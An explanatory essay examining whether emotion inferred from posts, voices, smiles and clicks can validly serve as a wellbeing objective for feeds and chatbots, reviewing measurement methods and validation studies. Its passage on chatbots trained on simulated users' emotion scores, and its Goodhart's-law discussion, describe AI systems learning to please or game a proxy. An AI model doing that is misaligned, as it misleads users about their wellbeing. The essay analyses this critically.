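# Whether emotion inferred from digital traces is a valid wellbeing target for AI systems

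## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Software can estimate how people feel from the records they leave when they use phones and computers, such as posts, messages, reactions, voice clips and camera images. The methods belong to affective computing, the branch of computer science concerned with recognising and simulating emotion. Researchers have used them to chart the mood of countries, to recommend music and films, and more recently to train chatbots. Some now propose making the estimate a goal in itself, so that designers would tune a feed or chatbot to raise its users' estimated happiness.

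Suppose a social network ranks posts by how cheerful its users' next posts are likely to be. For each post it could show Maria, a user, one program predicts what she will write afterwards and another scores the predicted text for cheerfulness. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of her feed. If she is likely to use exclamation marks after seeing a friend's holiday photos and to swear after seeing news of layoffs, the network ranks the photos above the news.

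Maria's network is invented, but Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) designed something similar in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*. Their video feed infers a user's emotion each day from scrolling, watching and liking. A day of much scrolling and little watching counts as "stressed", and a burst of likes and shares counts as "excited". Most of the time the feed prioritizes engagement. After three or more consecutive days of negative or neutral emotion, a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward) takes over and receives a bonus whenever the user moves out of a negative state. All 1,000 users were simulated. They spent an average of 2.14 days in negative states, compared with 5.22 under a feed that prioritized only engagement, and engagement fell by just 2.25%. In a separate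 comparison, however, removing the emotional reward only raised the number of negative days from 14.98 to 15.45. The emotion classifier was about 98% accurate, but accuracy was measured against labels derived from the same engagement data, and no person reported their feelings at any stage.

### Why not engagement, and why not just ask?

According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which grew out of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, most recommender systems (the software that picks and orders content) try to predict engagement. Engagement is a weighted mix of clicks, comments, watch time and similar measures. Early systems asked for ratings instead, but few users would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behaviour. Behaviour is a poor guide to benefit because people click on things they don't value, such as clickbait.

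*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured that gap on Twitter. In the study, 806 users judged the ten tweets that the platform's engagement algorithm would have shown them first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users only slightly preferred the algorithm's picks, and they liked its political picks less than the recent ones. People can even be heavy users of something they would rather be without. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of US college students, most of whom wished that social media platforms did not exist but used them because others did.

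The obvious remedy is to ask people, and platforms do. Facebook shows a sample of viewers of Reels, its short-video feed, a single question about how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's older rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules proposed. But Meta's engineers called survey feedback "extremely sparse", so they trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions in ranking videos. Precision rose to 63.2%. According to Partnership on AI, survey answers are sparse because people do not come to a platform to fill in surveys, they tire of them, and some kinds of people answer more than others. Asking how somebody's life is going takes more patience than asking about one video, and the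 answer may take months to change.

Software can score the emotion in people's posts without asking them anything. By August 2011, Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, were receiving roughly 20 million tweets a day. Inferred emotion is appealing mostly because it costs almost nothing to collect and, unlike engagement, might indicate something about how people feel.

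### Terms

Affect is how a person feels at a given time. Psychologists usually describe it by its valence, which ranges from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, which ranges from calm to activated. Contentment and elation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, and gloom and panic are both unpleasant but differ in the same way. A single cheerfulness score measures only valence, so a feed that soothes a user could score the same as one that pleasantly excites them.

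*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) distinguishes emotions, moods and attitudes. An emotion is short, intense and about something. A mood is more diffuse and lasts longer. An attitude, such as liking a singer, is a stable evaluation that need not involve any current feeling. A thumbs-up on a video is therefore mainly evidence of an attitude, and only indirectly evidence of affect.

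A digital trace is a record that someone leaves by using a device or service, and inferred affect is an estimate of that person's affect that software computes from such traces. Inferred affect can differ from felt affect, which is what the person experiences. Expressed affect is what the person's words or face show, and perceived affect is what an observer takes them to show.

A construct is what a measure is meant to capture, and a proxy is a quantity researchers measure because they cannot measure the construct directly or cheaply. A target, or objective, is the quantity that designers train or tune a system to raise. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes an objective function as a way to score how desirable any outcome is with a single number. Nothing in the objective leads the system to protect what that number leaves out.

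Wellbeing includes more than affect. Life satisfaction is a person's considered judgement of their life as a whole, usually given on a scale from 0 to 10. Eudaimonic wellbeing consists of meaning, purpose, competence and good relationships, as distinct from feeling good. The OECD's guidelines for national statisticians (2025) treat life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia as distinct components.

### From national mood to training signal

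In 2009 Facebook began charting what it called Gross National Happiness in the United States. Adam Kramer, then an intern on its data team, counted positive and negative words in status updates and described the approach in a 2010 paper. The index followed a weekly cycle and rose on holidays such as Mother's Day, roughly as one would hope from a measure of national mood.

Dodds and colleagues built a much larger instrument, the Twitter "hedonometer". They paid online workers to rate 10,222 common words for happiness from 1 to 9 ("laughter" got 8.50, "terrorist" 1.30), then averaged the ratings of the words in nearly 4.6 billion tweets from over 63 million accounts. They explicitly sought to measure happiness as people experience it in the moment, rather than their reflective evaluation of their lives. Later users of such scores have not always kept to this distinction.

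Neither index was used to steer a system. Recommender systems were the next step, and Hasan and Bunescu reviewed 207 papers on those that take account of affect or attitudes. These systems usually aim to match content to a user's state, for instance by suggesting quiet music after a stressful day. They use inferred affect to help predict what the user will like, but they still try to increase liking.

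Some chatbots are now trained with a simulated user's emotion as the reward. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), the simulated user reacts to each candidate reply, and the reply scores +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the resulting emotion is positive, neutral or negative. Training then favours replies that score better than the alternatives. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale. Its simulated user, also a language model, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every turn, and the final score divided by 100 is the chatbot's reward for the conversation. A small open model trained this way improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support. However, by default the same language model played the user in both training and the test, so the result mainly shows that a chatbot can learn to please a simulated user.

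### The argument

The case for tuning a system to raise inferred affect rests on three premises.

1. The estimate matches what people feel.
2. What people feel at a given moment amounts to their wellbeing, or at least tracks it.
3. Both links hold once a system works to raise the score.

Conclusion: a system that raises the score makes its users better off.

Premise 1 combines two claims that Jensen (2017) distinguishes in *Putting the methodological brakes on claims to measure national happiness through Twitter*. The first is that tweets accurately reflect people's happiness offline, and the second is that the software correctly reads the happiness in tweets. Maria can post cheerfully while miserable, and a program can take her sarcasm literally. Jensen also points out that Twitter users would have to resemble the general population. This matters a great deal for comparing US states but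 hardly at all for arranging Maria's feed.

Premise 2 has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that momentary feeling *amounts to* wellbeing, a philosophical position that many theories of wellbeing reject. Someone who thinks a good life consists mostly of purpose and friendship could still accept the weak version, which is the empirical claim that momentary feeling *tracks* wellbeing.

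Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the first two could be entirely true of posts that people wrote while nobody was trying to change them. Once the network ranks by predicted cheerfulness, it might improve Maria's mood. It might also show her many engagement and birth announcements, under which she will type "congratulations!" however she feels. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

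### Reading the evidence

"Matches" and "tracks" usually refer to a correlation coefficient, written r, which is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of values from their average. r ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so r = 0.3 means 9%.

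Even if the score correlates with felt affect, and felt affect correlates with life satisfaction, the score may not correlate with life satisfaction. If the first two correlations are both 0.5, the third could mathematically lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Separate studies supporting premises 1 and 2 therefore do not together provide evidence that the score tracks wellbeing, and that relationship has to be tested directly.

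It also matters whose variation the correlation describes. Here are three invented people, with felt mood and a software score on three days.

| | Felt mood (Mon, Tue, Wed) | Score (Mon, Tue, Wed) | Average mood | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 7, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cleo | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 10, 7 | 8 | 8 |

The between-person correlation, which compares the averages, is 1, and the software correctly ranks Cleo as happiest, then Ben, then Ana. The within-person correlation, which follows each person over time, is 0. Ana's mood climbs by two points from Monday to Wednesday, but her score ends where it began. Pooling all nine pairs gives r = 0.82, which might look like a good result. A score can also follow everyone's ups and downs but rank people wrongly because some of them use more exclamation marks. A feed acts on the same people day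 after day, so it needs a score with a high within-person correlation.

Neither kind of correlation shows what causes what. Helliwell and colleagues report that 15-year-old girls in Western Europe who spend more than seven hours a day on social media rate their wellbeing almost one point lower, out of 10, than girls who spend less than an hour. Social media may make them unhappy, or unhappy girls may use it more. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the treatment by chance, so that the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups.

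Researchers often express the difference between two conditions in standard deviations (SD), which lets them compare results from different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Milli and colleagues compared two sets of tweets for the same users, one picked by the engagement algorithm and one chronological. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger by 0.47 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would put the average pick at about the 68th percentile of the chronological tweets. Users' overall preference for the picks was close to zero, at 0.06 SD, and for political tweets it was −0.18 SD. Readers felt both angrier (by 0.27 SD) and happier (by 0.12 SD) after the algorithm's picks, so the algorithm would have counted as an improvement on a score that measured only happiness.

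### Monitor, constraint or objective

How good the measure has to be depends on how the network's owners use it. Suppose V is what the network already maximises, such as engagement, and S is its users' average inferred affect. If S is a monitor, the system maximises V and people check S from time to time. If S is a constraint, the system maximises V while keeping S at or above a set minimum. If S is an objective, the system maximises either S alone or a weighted sum V + λS, where λ is how much V the system will give up for a one-point rise in S.

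Monitors, constraints and objectives overlap in practice. When a floor binds, the system generally behaves as if it had a weighted objective, so a constraint limits the pressure on the measure without removing it. A monitor can also become an objective without any change to the code. Stray recounts that YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and its engineers looked for changes that would increase watch time by as little as 0.2%. They found around 150 such changes in 2016. They would presumably have worked just as hard to increase inferred cheerfulness if that had been the goal.

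A measure used as a monitor can be wrong about many individuals, provided the errors average out and do not drift. The score in the table would be adequate for comparing groups of people, but not for following their mood through the week. A measure used as a constraint has to be accurate when wellbeing is falling, and a floor that misses people who go quiet when they are miserable gives them little protection. A measure used as an objective has to be accurate for everything the system might do, including showing content that nobody has made yet. The feed that Jain and colleagues designed uses inferred emotion as a monitor until the third bad day and then as an objective to raise, relying on the same rules of thumb about scrolling for both.

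## How software infers emotion from words, voices, faces and clicks

Software that infers affect starts from human judgements, such as ratings of words, labels on tweets or marks on smiling faces, and extends them to traces that nobody has judged. The meaning of the software's estimate depends on who made the judgements and what they were asked. For example, a worker who labels strangers' tweets as happy or sad can only record perceived affect, so a program that reproduces her labels perfectly still estimates perceived affect.

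### Counting words

The simplest method uses a dictionary. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program popular with social scientists, checks each word of a text against lists for dozens of categories and reports the share of words on each list. Its positive-emotion list includes "happy", "pretty" and "good", according to *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015), which used the Italian version to analyze the Facebook posts of 201 adults. "I am so happy" scores 25% for positive emotion because one of its four words is on the list. "You look so happy" and "I am pretty tired" also score 25%, although the writer of the first may be envious and "pretty" in the second only means "fairly".

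LabMT, the word list behind the Twitter hedonometer, gives each word a rating instead of a yes or no. The score of a text T is the average rating of its words, weighted by how often each occurs:

h(T) = Σ h(wᵢ) fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where h(wᵢ) is the rating of word i on the scale from 1 to 9 and fᵢ is the number of times it appears. Dodds and colleagues leave out words rated between 4 and 6, because common neutral words such as "the" (4.98) would otherwise swamp the rest. "Lost the food" therefore scores (2.76 + 7.44) / 2 = 5.10, which is almost exactly neutral.

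If this filter leaves only the word "happy", then "I am so happy" and "You look so happy" both get the rating of "happy". In practice, the two scores might differ slightly. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), which compared several dictionaries, found that some function words, such as pronouns and articles, are not neutral in LabMT, so a pronoun could shift one of the averages. But that shift would come from how raters felt about the words "I" and "you" and wouldn't indicate which person was happy.

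Experts drew up the LIWC lists. For LabMT, Dodds and colleagues asked 50 online workers per word how the word made them feel. The LabMT ratings therefore record what people felt, but only when reading a word on its own. Dictionaries can disagree even about easy cases. "Laughter" has the highest happiness rating in LabMT but a negative rating in the MPQA dictionary.

After the filter, LabMT has 3,686 words, which make up about 23% of the words in tweets, so a twelve-word tweet contains about three rated words on average. Many errors cancel out over millions of tweets, but some do not. Twitter's measured happiness fell the day after the finale of the television series *Lost*, partly because people kept typing the title. Dodds and colleagues warn that their method is fallible for texts as short as a sentence, and that it captures only how people appear to others. Maria's network would apply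 it to single posts in order to make her feel better.

### Trained classifiers

A dictionary ignores word order, so it gives "not happy, just tired" and "not tired, just happy" the same score. Classifiers built on language models such as RoBERTa can distinguish the two. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, from which it learns how words depend on their neighbours. *Sentiment analysis and causal learning of COVID-19 tweets* used a version trained on over 58 million tweets. Developers then train the model further on a smaller set of texts that people have labelled negative, neutral or positive. Given a new text, the classifier outputs a probability for each of the three classes.

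If Maria posts "Last day at the old office, cake at four", a classifier might give probabilities of 0.2 for negative, 0.3 for neutral and 0.5 for positive. Researchers then have to turn these three probabilities into one number, and they do it in different ways.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, from 0 to 10 | 0 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Positive minus negative, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.3 |
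| Most likely class, as −1, 0 or 1 | positive is the largest | 1 |

The first two rules are equivalent because the probabilities add up to 1, so the weighted sum always equals 5 + 5 × (positive − negative). Here that is 5 + 5 × 0.3 = 6.5. The COVID-19 study subtracted the negative probability from the positive one. Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues (2026), in *Topic and Sentiment Trends in Semaglutide Discussions on X*, kept only the most likely class, which gives Maria's rather wistful post the highest possible score.

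None of these rules measures how strongly someone feels. A probability of 0.99 expresses the classifier's confidence in a label, and a mild remark such as "nice lunch" can get a probability that high for "positive". Under the first two rules, a text equally likely to be positive or negative gets the same score as one that is certainly neutral, so a message from someone torn about leaving a job could score the same as a purely factual message.

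Labels usually come from readers. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) checked a RoBERTa classifier of app reviews against human coders and found that they agreed on 75.3% of reviews. Most disagreements involved the neutral class, which the classifier used for 89 reviews and the coders for 41. The study also compared the classifier's labels with the reviewers' own star ratings. It reports the results as F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true labels that the software finds) and equals 1 when both are perfect. For the neutral class, F1 was 0.539 against the coders but only 0.138 against three-star ratings, because people who gave three stars often wrote clearly positive or negative text. The study counts the classifier's labels for those reviews as correct, which is fair if the labels are meant to describe the words. But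 the stars were the only judgement that came from the writers themselves, and the classifier failed to label most three-star reviews as neutral.

A post may also contain someone else's words. Momeni and colleagues collected 859,751 posts about the drug semaglutide, and fewer than half remained when they excluded reposts as a check. In their main analysis, someone who reposted an angry post without comment got the same score as the person who wrote it.

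### Prompted language models

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model to estimate how the writer of a text feels. Because the question is specifically about the writer, the model has a chance of distinguishing "I am so happy" from "You look so happy". It can also use the events that the text describes. "My manager moved the presentation to tomorrow and I haven't opened the slides" contains no obvious emotion word, but most readers could guess how its writer feels.

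Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, built a companion chatbot, PAIR, that makes such guesses. For a simple event, its prompt has the model reason in five stages based on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate what happens to them:

1. What does the situation mean to this person?
2. What did they want and expect?
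3. How did events depart from that?
4. How relevant is the event to their goals, who caused it, how new is it, and can they cope?
5. What feeling follows from all this?

For the postponed slides, the model might infer that the writer wanted to do well, expected more time and has little control. It would then rate the feeling as unpleasant and activated. PAIR reports valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) on scales from 1 to 9.

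PAIR relies on an existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than on thousands of examples labelled for the purpose. The model presumably draws on the large amount people have written about how events make people feel. Three researchers chose between four prompts by ranking their outputs for 30 real events. Each researcher contributed ten events from their own life or the lives of people close to them, so at least one rater knew each event well. PAIR also gets a little information about felt affect from its users. Each user describes one recent event and rates how it felt, and the software keeps notes on where its later estimates differed from the user's own ratings.

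In a two-week trial with 19 participants, 14 described occasions when PAIR had inferred a feeling or its cause without explicit emotion words. Its valence estimates tracked self-reports much more closely than a word list's did. But an event suggests only what people typically feel. Some people enjoy deadlines, and unless the model has learned that Maria does, it will attribute to her the feelings of an average person in her position.

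### Emojis and laughter

Writers sometimes label their own posts by adding emojis. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used this to score what people typed to a chatbot, and later used the score as a training reward. They started with DeepMoji, a model trained on a huge collection of tweets to predict which emojis the writer used, which assigns a probability to each of 64 common emojis. They gave more positive emojis higher weights and added up the weighted probabilities to get the score.

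If DeepMoji gives a message a 60% chance of a grin emoji, weighted 1, and a 40% chance of a frown, weighted −1 (invented figures), the message scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Writers choose the emojis themselves, so DeepMoji learns the emotion they express more directly than a classifier trained on readers' labels does. But the weights depend on how the researchers interpret each emoji, and a grin can be sarcastic.

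Jaques and colleagues measured laughter by counting how often the string "ha" occurred in the user's reply, so "hahaha" counts three times. Unless the program checks word boundaries, "what" and "hate" also count once each.

### Voices

Speech models use qualities of the voice such as pitch, loudness, speed and roughness, sometimes together with the words. Developers typically train them on recordings of actors performing emotions or on ordinary recordings that listeners have labelled. Actors express anger on instruction and may not feel it, and listeners can label only the emotion they perceive.

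Models that work from sound alone generally estimate arousal better than valence, because people tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch both when they are elated and when they are furious. PAIR had the opposite problem, and its arousal estimates corresponded only weakly to what users reported. Users spoke in 221 of its 1,093 sessions, but the software converted their speech to text before estimating anything, which discarded their tone of voice. One participant remarked that it is harder to judge how upset somebody is without meeting them face to face.

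### Smiles at a phone

People are less likely to control their expressions when looking at a phone alone than when writing a post for an audience, so a smile caught by the front camera is about as close to an involuntary trace as a phone can easily record. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025), Poh, Liao and colleagues, all of whom worked for Google, analysed 405,448 front-camera clips from 233 US adults over one week.

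Participants' phones recorded eight-second clips during the first ten minutes after each unlocking, as long as a face was visible. A neural network estimated the probability that the face was smiling. It was trained on 130,451 images, each labelled by three people, and it agreed with human labels on 90.8% of test images. The researchers used the logarithm of this probability as the smile's "intensity", treating the network's confidence as a measure of the expression's strength, as is also done with text classifiers. They then compared each person's scores with that person's own average.

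Smiling was lowest on Monday and peaked on Sunday. Its pattern across the week correlated at r = 0.92 with the happiness Americans had reported in a national poll. Its pattern across the day correlated at r = 0.80 with positive affect in earlier research in which people reconstructed their previous day and rated each part. Participants smiled slightly more on days when they walked more or were in brighter light, but screen time made no detectable difference.

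The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on only seven points, one for each day of the week. Any quantity that rises towards the weekend, such as restaurant bookings, would correlate well with reported happiness. More importantly, the poll and the smiles came from different people. Poh and colleagues did not compare the smiles with participants' own mood reports, so the study cannot show whether someone who smiles more than usual on a Tuesday feels better than usual that day.

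The clips were also not entirely candid. Participants did not know that anyone would study their smiles, since the data came from a project on measuring heart rate, but they knew about the camera, and a light came on when it recorded. They reviewed the clips before uploading them and could delete any of them. The median participant approved 84.4%. The researchers also did not know what was on the screen, so they could not tell a smile at a joke from a smile at good news about a biopsy.

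### Do faces reveal emotions?

Smile monitoring depends on a link between faces and feelings that psychologists have disputed for decades. Paul Ekman and his followers hold that a few basic emotions, including joy, anger and fear, each have a characteristic expression that people across cultures recognise. Critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that the link is too loose to support inferences about individuals. People often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and they make that face for other reasons, including politeness, concentration and habit. Culture and situation affect how often each happens.

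An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these rates. Suppose Maria is happy 30% of the time, and smiles in 20% of her happy moments and 5% of the others. She is then happy and smiling in 6% of all moments (0.3 × 0.2), and smiling but not happy in 3.5% (0.7 × 0.05). If the camera records a smile, the chance that she is happy rises from 30% to 63% (6 / 9.5). If it records no smile, which happens more than 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 27%, so most observations barely change the estimate.

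Poh and colleagues can accept most of this, since they describe a smile as a complex signal and an imperfect proxy. They combine thousands of clips, which can reveal a weekly rhythm even when each clip is weak evidence. But averaging removes only random error. If Maria's job requires her to smile at customers on video calls, every working day will look happier than it was, however many clips are combined.

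Psychologists have long treated the Duchenne smile, in which the muscle around the eye raises the cheek, as a sign of real enjoyment. The network did not separate Duchenne smiles from others, and Poh and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cheek movement may accompany any strong smile. They instead rely on the setting to argue that the smiles are genuine, since someone alone with a phone has little reason to be polite. That seems reasonable for scrolling but much less so for a video call.

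### One-tap reactions

With reaction buttons, users do the labelling themselves. Someone reading a Facebook post can choose among symbols such as a heart, a laughing face and an angry face, and a designer only has to decide what value to assign to each. The tap records what the user chose to express about that post, from a short menu and often in view of friends. For example, a sad face under a death notice usually expresses condolence, and a laughing face under a politician's speech may well express contempt.

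The meaning of a tap depends on the question asked. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, participants tapped an emoji as a coarse self-report of their mood. But people have to be willing to answer. Jaques and colleagues put up and down arrows beside their chatbot's replies and told people to use them, but got too few votes to train on effectively.

### Felt, expressed and perceived affect

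The three kinds of affect agree when a happy person writes "I'm so happy" to a friend who believes it. They may differ in the examples below. The first example sentence comes from *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), and the feelings in the table are invented.

| Trace | Felt | Expressed | Perceived | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love morning classes", meant ironically | Annoyance | Annoyance, in cheerful words | Annoyance by friends, delight by strangers | High |
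| A receptionist's smile at a rude guest | Irritation | Pleasure | Pleasure or good manners | High |
| "So sorry for your loss", to a distant colleague | Very little | Sorrow | Sorrow or courtesy | Low |
| "Thrilled about the new targets!", where the boss will see it | Dread | Enthusiasm | Enthusiasm or flattery | High |

Better software could fix the first error. Anyone who knows the writer would recognize the annoyance in her message, and a model with access to her earlier posts might detect it. The other three errors would remain even if software read the words or the face perfectly, because the person is expressing something they do not feel. The condolence also shows that the errors can make someone seem to feel worse than they do. Maria's reply would score low, so her network would tend to hide the news that a friend's mother has died.

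Li and colleagues tested how well observers identify the emotions writers mean to express. They had 123 US social media users submit a total of 729 of their own posts and mark every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled the same posts. Average F1 against the writers' labels was 0.28 for strangers of a different background, 0.32 for strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.40 for the language models. These scores are lower than they would be on a simple valence scale, because choosing "joy" where the writer chose "excitement" counted as an error. The writers were labelling what their posts expressed rather than how they felt, so observers and models often disagreed with them even about expressed emotion. Some writers marked "neutral" on posts full of emotional language.

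Inferring what people feel from what they express adds its own errors. Settanni and Marengo found no significant relationship between the use of positive words and self-reported distress, and suggested that people may be managing the impression they make. In *GenAI-DBT*, participants who used the mindfulness chatbot came to write more positively than those who used a general chatbot, but the two groups did not report significantly different moods. The pilot may have been too small to detect a difference in mood, or the mindfulness chatbot may mainly have taught people to write more positively.

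People can also express an emotion more strongly than they feel it. One participant in the PAIR trial objected, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Seven others also said the software recognized the direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength. Some then changed how they wrote. One woman softened her wording so that PAIR would not exaggerate her emotions, while another participant spelled feelings out because its readings were too flat. Their later messages reflected what they had learned about the software as well as how they felt.

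## Whether inferred emotion matches what individuals say they feel

The simplest way to check an estimate of someone's feelings is to ask them. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to rate how they feel, and researchers compare these ratings with the emotions software infers from digital traces over the same hours. For Maria's network, the relevant measure is the within-person correlation, which shows how closely changes in a person's inferred emotion follow changes in their own ratings.

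To isolate people's ups and downs, researchers subtract each person's average from their self-ratings and from the software's scores. Someone who usually reports a 5 and today reports a 6 counts as +1, and so does someone who usually reports a 2 and today reports a 3. Any agreement between the ratings and the scores then can't come from some people being generally more cheerful than others. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (2022) notes that few studies of language and emotion have looked at changes within a person. Several of the studies below mix those changes with differences between people.

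### Counting emotion words

In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window…?*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) compared the emotion words in young adults' Facebook posts, counted with LIWC, with how the writers said they felt. Across four experience-sampling studies with 311 participants in total, neither measure predicted the other. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently predict the writers' reported feelings, so the posts contained information about feelings that LIWC did not detect.

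More data might not help. When Kross and colleagues simulated increasingly large samples, statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of the six models they were in the opposite direction from the one expected. A platform with billions of posts could therefore find a highly significant link between emotion words and mood and still get its direction wrong.

Word counts did no better on speech. In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 185 students who wore a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for about a week. Four times a day, the students also rated their emotions over the past hour. None of LIWC's emotion scores rose and fell with these ratings, although the study was large enough to detect fairly weak links. Ratings by research assistants who listened to the recordings tracked the students' own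 much better, with standardized coefficients (roughly comparable to correlations) of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion.

The listeners could hear tone of voice, and they could also tell from context that "great" is not positive in "a great disaster." In an earlier check that Sun and colleagues cite, three people looked at 1,000 uses of LIWC emotion words in context and judged that about 30% did not convey the intended emotion. The topics students talked about were slightly more informative. Of 30 themes that software extracted from the transcripts, only mathematics was still linked to mood after correction for the number of tests. Students felt less positive when they talked about it.

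Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, examined separately two steps that the other studies combine, from the feeling to the post and from the post to the score. Panger sampled the emotions of 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users for a week and had them rate the emotions in their own recent posts. People who rated their posts as more positive also felt more positive on average (r = 0.44 on Facebook and 0.47 on Twitter). These are between-person correlations, so they don't show whether posts track changes in one person's mood over time. They may also be somewhat inflated, since someone rating an old post might remember their mood when they wrote it.

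On both platforms, writers' ratings of the emotion in their posts correlated with their emotions in daily life at 0.62 for loneliness but below 0.2 for anger, so people who post angrily are barely angrier than others in daily life. When Panger replaced the writers' ratings with LIWC scores, the overall correlation fell to 0.09 on Facebook and 0.06 on Twitter, neither distinguishable from zero. Most of the loss came from LIWC's scoring of the posts. The median Facebook post had eight words, only one of them on a LIWC emotion list, and LIWC's score for a single post correlated at only about 0.2 with the writer's own rating.

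Private messages might be more candid than posts. In *Sochiatrist*, Massachi, Fong and colleagues (2020) collected two weeks of messages from 25 students, who also filled in a 20-item mood checklist three times a day that scored positive and negative affect separately. The researchers tried to infer affect from the messages using LIWC, VADER (a newer dictionary tool tuned for social media) and a panel of three human readers. The readers saw all the messages a student had sent within 12 hours of a checklist and discussed each case until they agreed, which took about four minutes per case.

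| Method | Correlation with positive affect | Correlation with negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |
| VADER | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Human readers | 0.30 | 0.29 |

These figures pool 110 checklists from different students, so part of each correlation may come from differences between people. Even so, the judgments of three people who had a whole day of someone's private messages accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how that person said they felt. Their judgments matched the self-reports more closely in the 21 cases where they felt confident, with a correlation of 0.45 for positive affect.

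One student was trying to move a paper deadline and needed a doctor's note. The messages contained few negative words, so the software missed the distress, but the readers correctly inferred it from the situation. The readers misjudged another student, who had won some money and was buying presents for their parents. They imagined excitement, but the student reported positive affect close to the bottom of the scale. The readers also assumed that distress rules out enjoyment. Their positive and negative ratings correlated at −0.51, whereas the students' own correlated at +0.20. One student who wrote of being emotionally, mentally and physically exhausted scored high on both positive and negative affect, so subtracting negative from positive would put that student near neutral.

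### Whether newer models do better

Language models match people's feelings better than word lists do, as one would expect given that they can use context much as the human readers did. But how well they match depends heavily on the text they are given.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast recordings that listeners had labelled for emotion, then tested the models on other recordings for which the speakers had rated their own feelings. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which asks for more than r does. A high r requires only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together in proportion. A high CCC requires the numbers to be the same:

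CCC = 2 r sₓ sᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (mₓ − mᵧ)²)

where sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations of the two sets and mₓ and mᵧ are their averages. Suppose someone's mood on three days is 1, 2 and 3, and the software says 3, 4 and 5. Then r = 1, because the software gets every change right. But the averages differ by 2, which adds 4 to the denominator, and the CCC is only 0.25. The CCC is never further from zero than r is. It is stricter than a feed strictly needs, since software that always reads Maria as two points too happy could still tell when her mood changes.

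The recordings came from two collections. In one, speakers gave unscripted monologues of about two minutes and immediately rated how they felt. In the other, speakers acted out conversations and watched them back before rating themselves. The table gives the CCC for the podcast-trained models.

| Recordings | What the model used | Dimension | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
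| Monologues | Sound | Arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Monologues | Sound | Valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Monologues | Words | Valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Acted conversations | Sound | Arousal | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted conversations | Sound | Valence | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For the monologues, a model that predicted fairly well how aroused a speaker *seemed* could barely predict how aroused the speaker *felt*. Training on more observers' labels is unlikely to fix this, because the observers' ratings, averaged over each monologue, agreed with the speakers' at only 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal. The best models also reached about 0.35 for valence, so they already matched the observers.

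Self-reports are closer to observers' labels in the acted conversations, but this may overstate how well observers can infer what people feel. Actors make emotions visible, and speakers who rate themselves from a video are partly rating what any viewer can see. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that rating from video explains the closer match.

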